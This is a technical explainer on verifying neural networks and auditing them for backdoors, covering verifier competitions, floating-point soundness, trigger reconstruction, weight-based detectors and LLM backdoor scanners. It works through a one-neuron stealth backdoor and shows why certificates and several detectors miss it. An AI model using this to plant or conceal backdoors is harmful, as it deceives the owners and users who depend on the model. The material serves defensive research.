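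*Branch and bound* applies this idea to large networks. The verifier first tries bounds that are quick to compute on the whole region. If they fail, it splits one unstable neuron, or the input region itself, and tries again on each part, until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron, the network is linear within that part, and a standard solver can check it exactly. Branch and bound is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. But $k$ unstable neurons can produce up to $2^k$ cases.

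Other verifiers translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For $h_2$ in the example, writing $z = x_1 - x_2$, the constraints are

$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge z, \quad h_2 \le z + 0.6\,(1 - a), \quad h_2 \le 1.0\,a, \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The variable $a$ records which case applies. If the solver may also choose fractions for $a$, it gets the same upper line as before. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that some of these verifiers first calculate bounds that take little compute, because a neuron whose sign is already known needs no such variable.

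They call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A program that searches for adversarial examples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete in this sense, but not sound. The stricter definition used here also requires a complete verifier to find a counterexample whenever the property is false.

### What NP-hardness implies

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems for which a proposed solution, here a counterexample, can be checked quickly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no complete verifier can handle every ReLU network in time polynomial in its size.

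A ReLU network can encode a logical puzzle, which is why the problem is so hard. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the solver must choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every one of a list of clauses holds, where a clause might be "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

$$\max\{1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3,\ 0\}$$

outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives the number of failed clauses. Two more neurons per variable can compute $\max\{x_i, 0\} - \max\{2x_i - 1, 0\}$, which is positive for every $x_i$ strictly between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. An input that makes both totals zero solves the puzzle, so a complete verifier for ReLU networks can solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

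The NP-hardness theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100 instances of a benchmark built from 3-SAT puzzles with 2 to 100 variables. Fast, incomplete verifiers, such as those using interval bounds, can also still prove many true properties. But the theorem does suggest that some robust networks will remain too hard for any complete method to verify, however good the software becomes.

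Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may involve millions of cases. A user who can't repeat the calculation has to trust the verifier.

### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The latest results are from July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Most of the tools ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

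α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, came first. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as possible. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 (92%). Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

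The table shows some of the benchmarks. An instance counts as solved if the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 100% | 100% |
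| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 100% | 88.9% |

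The small sentence classifiers, which supplied almost a third of all instances, raised α,β-CROWN's overall solve rate from 91% to 94%.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances, some of which allowed only one pixel to change and others every pixel. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, so their designers had to make them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might succeed. They label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For the traffic-sign networks, which round most weights to +1 or −1, the tools solved instances only by finding counterexamples and never proved robustness.

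These percentages are not the share of images that a verifier can certify, because the designers of several benchmarks removed instances that were too easy and, for the transformers, also those where an attack had succeeded. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first again in 2025, solving 2,575 instances, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. The main track had 16 benchmarks that year, down from 24, so the totals do not measure a year's progress.

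Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple runs an attack and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of the instances, mostly by finding counterexamples, and produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

### How much accuracy a proof costs

One of the competition's benchmarks used networks trained to be easier to certify. The benchmark's designer had tried to certify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. A network's *certified accuracy* is the share of images that it labels correctly and for which there is a proof of local robustness.

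| Largest change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255, the most robust network in RobustBench scores far higher, with 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, but the second figure comes from attacks, not proofs. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, provided the proofs are sound and apply to the deployed program. An owner who requires a proof for each image currently gives up much of the network's accuracy. For larger networks, randomized smoothing offers a statistical alternative that certifies a classifier's majority vote over noisy copies of an input.

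The time-outs also affect comparisons between networks. The wide network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but its true robust accuracy would be 74.6% if all the images that timed out were robust. The verifier's time limit may therefore explain the wide network's lower score.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributed many of its errors to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Tools lost 150 points for each wrong answer and earned 10 for each right one.

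The organisers usually don't know the true answer, so when tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. If every tool wrongly claims a proof, the error goes unnoticed. On the vision-transformer benchmark, a tool named ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, far more than any other tool. The designers had removed the instances with known counterexamples, so a broken verifier that claimed a proof every time could have achieved the same score. ACT may have been right, but it had given ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

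Another benchmark addresses this problem with 60 instances, many of which contain planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, while SuperSimple, which relies on an attack, found none. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

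### A correct certificate for a model with a backdoor

Even a perfect verifier can certify a model that contains a backdoor. In the earlier example of a stealth attack, the attacker adds the neuron

$$A(x) = \max\{1000\,\langle x, x'\rangle - 950,\ 0\}$$

to the score of a chosen label, in a feature space of 30 dimensions where the trigger's vector $x'$ has length 1. Suppose that a validation vector $x$ has an inner product of 0.1 with $x'$. For any point $y$ within distance $r$ of $x$,

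$$\langle y, x'\rangle = \langle x, x'\rangle + \langle y - x, x'\rangle \le 0.1 + r.$$

When $r \le 0.85$, the inner product cannot exceed 0.95, so the added neuron outputs zero throughout the ball. A verifier that calculates this bound can ignore the neuron, just as it could ignore the bend in $h_1$. The clean and modified models give the same output everywhere in the ball, so they get the same certificate, which is correct for both.

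An inner product of 0.1 is ordinary, since two unit vectors in random directions in 30 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.18 in magnitude. The theorem on stealth attacks requires every validation vector to have an inner product below 0.9, so the neuron stays inactive within a distance of at least 0.05 around each one.

The radius of 0.85 is a distance between feature vectors. If the feature map can stretch distances by a factor of up to 100, the certificate is guaranteed to cover only image changes of length up to 0.0085. An owner who wants a guarantee about pixels has to verify the whole network, including the feature map.

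A verifier would find the neuron if the owner asked about a ball that reached far enough into the region where it fires. At $r = 0.9$, the ball around $x$ includes a point where the neuron adds 50 to the attacker's label. But the ball that contains all the feature vectors has a radius of only 1, so even an unmodified classifier would rarely keep the same label across a ball that large. The verifier would probably return an ordinary adversarial example instead of one that activates the neuron.

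Proofs over balls still cover much more of the space than tests at single points. Suppose the feature vectors are spread uniformly over the unit sphere and the owner tries to certify 10,000 of them with a radius of 0.3. The chance that at least one ball reaches the region where the neuron fires is about 32%, compared with less than two in a trillion for 10,000 single-point tests. However, much of the overlap lies outside the unit ball, where there may be no real inputs, and the neuron would stand out only if the clean model were robust at that radius. The 32% chance also falls below one in $10^{20}$ in 200 dimensions.

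### Asking about the whole space

The added neuron is easy to notice for anyone who can examine how steeply the score changes everywhere. The points $0.95\,x'$ and $x'$ are only 0.05 apart, but the neuron's output rises from 0 to 50 between them. A suitable global property is

$$|F(x) - F(y)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x, y \text{ in the unit ball with } \|x - y\| \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, the modified model violates this property unless the clean score falls by at least 40 over the same step. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, and a complete verifier would eventually find a violation.

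To check the property, the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once, on inputs from anywhere in the input space. This makes most neurons unstable, so the bounds are loose and the verifier has a very large number of cases to check. Before 2026, the file format used by VNN-COMP could not express properties that apply the same network twice, but the new version can. Verifiers can handle properties of a whole space when it has few dimensions. In one 2026 benchmark, on controllers with two to six inputs, three tools solved all 12 instances over the entire range of states.

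Any classifier that uses both labels on a connected space gives different labels to some nearby points on opposite sides of its decision boundary. The three-neuron classifier, for example, labels (1, 0.31) "A" and (1, 0.29) "B". A verifier checking that no two nearby points have different labels would return such a pair for an unmodified model as well as for a modified one, so the result would be useless.

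One way to refine the property is to exempt inputs near the boundary. If $m(x)$ is the lead of the winning label's score over the next highest, the refined property requires that

$$m(x) \ge m_0 \ \text{ and } \ \|x - y\| \le \delta \quad \text{imply that } x \text{ and } y \text{ have the same label.}$$

A proof can require that small input changes never alter the label where it has a clear lead over the alternatives. An unmodified classifier can satisfy this property because the lead is small near its decision boundaries. The one-neuron attack violates it if the original label has a clear lead just outside the region where the neuron fires, since a small change to an input there can alter the label. Alternatively, the classifier can answer "don't know" wherever the lead is small, and the property then forbids only direct switches from one definite label to another.

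### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant can prove the refined property for all inputs at once. If the lead of one label over another changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an input with a lead of $m$ keeps its label within a distance of $m/L$. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance gives a simple upper limit on $L$. In the three-neuron example, each of the two layers can stretch Euclidean distances by up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $L$ is at most 2. The input (1, 0.8) has a score of 1.0, so it is robust within a distance of 0.5, which is again the true limit.

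In deep networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Designers can get useful certificates by limiting how much each layer stretches its input during training, but this also restricts what the network can learn.

Unlike with local certificates, a stealth attack can reduce the certified radius of every input, including those far from the trigger. Suppose the clean model has $L = 100$ and an input has a lead of 20, so its certified radius is 0.2. The added neuron can raise the limit on $L$ to 1,100, which reduces the radius to about 0.018. An owner who had recorded the original $L$ would notice the change at once.

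Without such a record, a large constant is weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary training also produces steep networks. The attacker can also make the neuron less steep by lowering its threshold, and doing so hardly raises the risk of discovery in high dimensions.

Some verifiers test narrower claims about hidden modifications. They can search for any trigger of a stated form, such as a patch of limited size. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) does this for small networks with statistical confidence. Equivalence verification compares the deployed model with a trusted copy.

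### A proof about numbers the computer does not use

The proofs so far treat weights and scores as real numbers. A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each number and rounds the result of almost every operation. If a machine kept three significant digits, it would round 1,000 + 1 to 1,000, so $1{,}000 + 1 - 1{,}000$ would give 0. The same calculation in the order $1{,}000 - 1{,}000 + 1$ would give 1.

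Szász and colleagues give an example in which the order of operations changes the result in double precision, a common format with 53 significant binary digits. With rounding downwards, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The result also depends on the format, since $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides this work among many units. The order of the additions can depend on the hardware and the software library, and may vary from one run to the next. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input. To certify a deployed classifier, a verifier would have to show that every output it could produce, under any order of additions that might occur, gives the right label.

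Many verifiers account for rounding errors in their own calculations. In interval arithmetic, for example, they round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the true real-number result always lies in between. This makes the proof valid for the theoretical network, but not necessarily for the deployed one, which may add numbers in an order that the proof does not cover. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this unless the deployed program also used it. Szász and colleagues showed that verifiers with sound proofs about the theoretical network can, for this reason, miss faults in the deployed one.

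Rounding errors are usually harmless if nobody has tampered with the network and its scores have a clear margin. In the three-neuron example with $r = 0.4$, the score never falls below 0.2, and rounding errors are millions of times smaller. They matter when a score is very close to zero. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in the 2025 competition that violated the property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted violations that held only within a tolerance of one millionth, the number of results counted as incorrect rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 0 to 19 for the verifier NNV.

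In 2026, the organisers checked all counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, and they required each input to satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not count the result against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right in general.

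### Closing the gap

One remedy is to prove that the winning label leads by more than the largest possible rounding error. When $n$ numbers are added in any order, the rounding error is at most about $(n - 1)u$ times the sum of their absolute values, where $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision. For 3,072 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this bound is about 0.018. The verifier has to carry such bounds through every layer, so it loses some proofs that would have succeeded in real arithmetic. If the absolute values add up to a billion, the bound exceeds 180,000 and the verifier can prove nothing. It then reports "unknown" instead of a false proof, which is inconvenient for the owner but safe.

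The owner can also fix the order and precision of every operation in the deployed program and verify that exact program. This loses some of the speed of parallel hardware. The certificate also applies only to that version of the program, so an update to a software library could invalidate it even if the weights stay the same.

Fixed-point arithmetic represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so adding them gives the same result in any order as long as no number becomes too large to store. Szász and colleagues mention it as an alternative that allows sound verification of the deployed network, because the rounding error has a known limit. The owner has to convert the network to coarser numbers, which can reduce its accuracy, and the verifier has to model the conversion.

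PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for its calculations on CPUs, though it also uses GPUs for large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants. In 2025, Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound for programs whose order of operations can vary between runs, and they argued that this would take much more computation than verifying the theoretical network.

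## How to search a model for a hidden trigger

An auditor who has no trusted copy of a model to compare it with can still search for a trigger, or for the traces that a backdoor tends to leave in the network's weights or activations (the values its neurons output). Each search method assumes something about the backdoor, for example that one small pattern works on many images, and can miss a backdoor that doesn't fit that assumption.

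### Reconstructing the trigger

If a small patch turns almost any image into a "7", an auditor who has the weights can look for such a patch by optimisation. This approach goes back to Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It takes the network and a set of clean images $u$. For each label $t$ in turn, it looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that minimise

$$\sum_{u} L\big((1-m)\,u + m\,p,\ t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i.$$

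The number $m_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the pattern replaces pixel $i$. The first term is small when the network labels all the altered images $t$, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the altered area small. The program follows the gradient, as in an attack on a single image, but searches for one change that works on every image.

A working pattern exists even for a clean network, because a large enough patch can cover the image with a picture of a 7. The sign of a backdoor is an unusually small pattern. If nine of the ten labels need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only nine pixels, the auditor has good reason to suspect a backdoor for the tenth label.

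Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, review the methods developed in a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. They note that trigger reconstruction assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in the feature space. It can also be slow, because the search has to cover every possible target label. For object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one image, older tools such as Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours per model. A later tool, ODSCAN, cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and regions.

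A small pattern that works is not proof of tampering either, because clean networks can have "natural" triggers, which are strong features of one class that override everything else in the image. A tool called Ex-Ray tries to recognise them by finding the neurons that distinguish the two classes. Swapping these neurons' values between images of the two classes also swaps the labels. If the suspected trigger acts through much the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this check improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41%.

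### Looking for traces in the activations

An auditor who also has the training data can look for poisoned examples in it. In the method of spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018, the auditor collects the feature vectors of all training examples with a given label and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each example then gets the score

$$\langle \phi(u) - \bar{\phi},\, v\rangle^2,$$

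where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average feature vector for that label. The examples with the highest scores are the suspects. A related method, activation clustering, divides the vectors for each label into two groups and checks whether one of them looks like a separate population.

Both methods assume that the poisoned examples lie apart from the genuine ones in the feature space. If the poisoned examples make up a fraction $q$ of the examples with that label, and their average is a distance $D$ from the average of the genuine ones, they add $q(1-q)D^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. With 5% poisoned examples and a distance of 10, the variance rises from an ordinary value of 1 to 5.75, so this direction is likely to stand out. If only one example in 10,000 is poisoned, the variance rises to about 1.01.

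These methods cannot find a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the finished network, because the training data contain no trace of it. Other methods examine how a model reacts to fresh inputs. One TrojAI team measured how strongly the decisions of game-playing agents depended on each part of what they observed, then trained a classifier to recognise backdoored agents from these measurements. The classifier's AUC was 0.99 in one game and 0.98 in a randomised version, without retuning. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

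### Training a detector on other models

The team's classifier learned from agents already known to be clean or backdoored, and the same approach works with weights alone. The auditor trains or collects many models of both kinds, reduces each to a list of numbers (such as the largest and average weight in each layer), and trains an ordinary classifier on these lists. The auditor does not need to run the suspect model or guess what the trigger looks like.

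A detector of this type had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven TrojAI rounds, but only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 on one set of malware detectors. In most rounds, it processed all the models in under an hour. In an experiment that held the dataset and trigger type fixed, it was less accurate on larger models, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes.

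A detector that uses individual weights has to account for the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so the same position in the list of weights may mean different things in two networks. Sorting the weights by size removes this ambiguity but loses each weight's original position. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from different random starting points, but lowered it from a perfect score to 0.80 for one group of networks.

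This approach assumes that the suspect model resembles the models the detector learned from, both in design and in how an attacker would have installed a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that overfitting to the supplied models remained a problem throughout the programme.

### How well the detectors worked

In each TrojAI round, the organisers trained models with and without backdoors, released some of them to the teams and tested the teams' detectors on others they kept secret. The table compares the AUC of a simple linear classifier on the models' weights with that of the best other detector. The linear classifier's figure is the best of seven configurations, so it may be somewhat too high.

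| Task | Models available for training | Linear classifier on weights | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, two designs | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, more varied models | 121 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Game playing | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game playing, randomised | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

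The models in the second object-detection round used several datasets and designs. The linear classifier did little better than guessing, while ODSCAN, which reconstructs triggers, reached 0.93. Across 17 rounds, the best method in each round among those that Reese and colleagues group under trigger reconstruction scored between 0.86 and 1.00, except for 0.71 on a set of network-traffic classifiers.

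A detector with an AUC of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. If the auditor sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of clean models, it will find about 67% of the backdoored ones. In a repository of 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, it would find about seven and raise about 500 false alarms.

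The organisers also tested detectors on backdoors that worked only some of the time. For models that answer questions, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 on reliable backdoors varied widely on less reliable ones, and the worst was close to guessing, though only 12 models had these less reliable backdoors. Detectors have also failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked.

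### Searching language models

Gradient search works by changing values gradually, which isn't possible with individual words. So PICCOLO, a tool for text classifiers, replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words with high weights, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them with backdoors, its AUC was around 0.9.

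BAIT, a tool for models that generate text, reconstructs the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. Poisoned training teaches the model to produce the words of this response in a fixed order, so placing the first word after an ordinary prompt tends to bring out the rest. BAIT tries every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of the response and checks whether some continuation stays highly probable across many prompts. It had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and the response together, and it scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round. BAIT depends on the attacker having planted a fixed response, and a backdoor that makes a model write different insecure code each time may not have one.

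Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues describe finding triggers in large language models as an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The programme also did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are public. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, which may include poisoned training examples. It then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers, using signs such as unusual patterns in the model's attention (the part of the network that relates words to one another). The scanner needs no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor, but it gives no formal guarantee and does not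 repair the model. According to AI News, the main option for a flagged model is to discard it.

Evidence on how well the scanner works is limited. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, and that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's assumption that a model will reveal its trigger in freely generated text. The test model had a backdoor that responded to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered a single model, and its trigger was much vaguer than a fixed phrase.

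An auditor may be able to expose a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

It can be easier to recognise a backdoor when it acts than to find its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which a linear test on a model's activations detected that the model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to build the test did not contain the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated prompts with triggers from ordinary ones almost perfectly, in models with one and eight billion parameters, but its researchers knew the triggers.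 Such tests can monitor a model in use, but they don't reveal the trigger to an auditor before someone uses it.

### Proving that no small trigger exists

When a search finds no trigger, the auditor still does not know whether one exists. Pham and Sun developed a method that can give strong evidence that a model has no trigger of a specified kind. They define a trigger as a rectangle of pixel values that the attacker stamps at the same place on every image. Its success rate is the share of images whose predicted label it changes to the target label. The auditor chooses the rectangle's size, the target label and a success rate $\theta$, and the method tries to rule out every such trigger with a success rate of at least $\theta$.

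A verifier can rule out a hidden trigger by checking small random sets of $K$ images. If a trigger with success rate $\theta$ exists, it works on all $K$ images with probability $\theta^K$, so the probability that no trigger works on the whole set is at most $1 - \theta^K$. For $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, this bound is 41%. If the verifier can prove, for clearly more than 41% of such sets, that no trigger works on the whole set, then no trigger with a 90% success rate exists.

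For each set, the verifier works as follows.

1. It chooses a position for the rectangle. A 3×3 patch has 676 possible positions on a 28×28 image.
2. For each image in the set, it lets the nine covered pixels take any value from 0 to 1, keeps the others fixed and bounds every neuron by linear expressions (a form of abstract interpretation). This gives constraints that the nine values must satisfy to produce the target label.
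3. It combines the constraints from all the images. If no nine values satisfy them all, no trigger at this position works on the whole set. Often a single image that no patch can turn into the target label is enough to show this.
4. If the constraints leave some possibility open, the bounds may just be too loose. The program then looks for a real trigger by optimisation and measures its success rate on the test images.

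The set counts as proved only if the verifier excludes every position.

A sequential test then decides when there is enough evidence. It compares two values for the true share of sets that the verifier can prove, $p_0 = 0.4195$ and $p_1 = 0.3995$, one percentage point above and below the critical value. If $z$ of the first $n$ sets are proved, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}.$$

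With error rates of 1%, the method classifies the network as safe when $R$ falls to about 0.0101 and stops without a conclusion when $R$ reaches 99. Each proved set multiplies $R$ by 0.952, so the method needs at least 95 sets to classify a network as safe. Pham and Sun's example network needed 95 sets for the target label 0 and 188 for the label 2, which means the verifier failed to prove about 55 of the 188.

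A "safe" verdict is therefore a statistical conclusion, although each set it relies on comes with a proof. The 1% limit on the chance of wrongly declaring a network safe also applies only when the true share is at or below $p_1$. For $K = 5$, the limit covers triggers that succeed at least 90.3% of the time, slightly above the nominal 90%.

### The MNIST experiments

Pham and Sun tested the method on 51 networks that classify MNIST digits. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the largest had 1,024 neurons in a layer. Each network had ten target labels, which made 510 tasks in total.

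In the first experiment, the verifier used the first 100 test images, excluding any that the network misclassified or that already had the target label. For 455 of the 510 tasks (89%), it proved that no 3×3 trigger works on all the remaining images. This result covers even the largest networks, but it is weak because a trigger that works on all but one of the images could still exist.

The second experiment used the full statistical method on six of the smaller networks. With $K = 5$ and $\theta = 0.9$, the method found three networks safe for all ten target labels and a fourth safe for nine. Ruling out triggers with a success rate of only 80% was harder because a perfect run needs at least 155 sets instead of 95. Several tasks ran out of time. At the 80% level, the program also found natural triggers for two labels in an untampered network.

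The researchers then trained 45 networks on data in which 20% of the images contained a white 3×3 square. The program reconstructed the exact square for 33 of the networks, taking an average of 50 seconds per network. In the other 12, the poisoning had not produced a backdoor with at least 80% success, so the program did not start a search. The 33 successes are less impressive than they look because the program searched only with images on which the researchers already knew the square worked.

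The method is limited to small networks and simple triggers. The first experiment took almost four hours for the largest network. A 224×224 photograph would have 73 times as many positions for a 3×3 patch and would need a bigger network. The auditor can cover other trigger shapes with a larger rectangle, and the result is still sound, but the bounds may become too loose to prove anything. The method does not cover triggers that differ from image to image. Pham and Sun point out that ruling these out would require proving local robustness, since an adversarial change is a trigger made for one image.

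### Why these methods miss the added neuron

In the earlier one-neuron example, the added neuron outputs zero unless an input's inner product with the trigger's feature vector $x'$ exceeds 0.95. The trigger is a single input, not a pattern that works when stamped on other images. If an auditor had shown that no 3×3 patch reaches a 90% success rate, that would almost certainly still be true after the neuron was added.

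Gradients don't guide a search toward the trigger. Wherever the neuron's output is zero, its slope is also zero, so the modified network has the same gradient as the clean one. Starting from ordinary images, Neural Cleanse would take the same steps on both networks and reach the same result, unless it entered the tiny region where the neuron fires. A sigmoid neuron's output is never exactly zero, but at an inner product of 0.1, the sigmoid neuron described earlier has a slope of about $10^{-76}$, which rounds to zero in single precision.

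The added neuron outputs zero on all the auditor's data, so methods that examine activations are unlikely to find it. Methods that examine weights are more likely to find it if its weights are large enough to stand out from those of neighbouring neurons, but a detector trained on poisoned models may miss a single edited neuron.

Triggers that an attacker installs by poisoning are easier to recover in principle. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors where the rule that separates triggers from other inputs affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Any training procedure that installs such a rule has in effect learned it from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same procedure. It also follows that a rule that is too hard to learn cannot be installed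 this way. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the defender could recover every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

The theorem does not provide a way for the defender to get examples of the trigger, which is usually an auditor's main difficulty. It also excludes direct changes to the weights, so it does not apply to the added neuron.

An auditor who can read the weights could examine the neurons one at a time instead of searching for inputs that change the label. Before the ReLU sets negative values to zero, the added neuron computes $1000\,\langle x, x'\rangle - 950$, so the auditor could read the trigger $x'$ from its weights. The auditor could calculate the most that each neuron could add to a score anywhere in the unit ball, which is 50 for this one, and list the neurons that could have a large effect but output zero on all the available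 data. This calculation is harder for a neuron deep inside a network, because later layers can amplify or cancel its output. Untampered networks can also contain neurons that output zero on the available data, so the auditor would still have to work out which of the listed neurons, if any, an attacker had planted.

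## How to compare a deployed model with a trusted copy

An auditor who has a reference model, a trusted copy of the classifier, can look for modifications without guessing what a trigger looks like or which silent neurons are suspicious. If the deployed model should be identical to the reference model, comparing the two files bit by bit will reveal any edit. The comparison is harder when someone has legitimately converted the model to another format, because almost every bit may then differ.

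### Hashing and signing

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The auditor therefore needs only the hash of the reference model. A stealth attack that leaves every validation output the same still changes a neuron's weights, so it changes the hash.

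An attacker who could replace both the model and its published hash would defeat this check. To prevent this, the model's maker digitally signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this hash.

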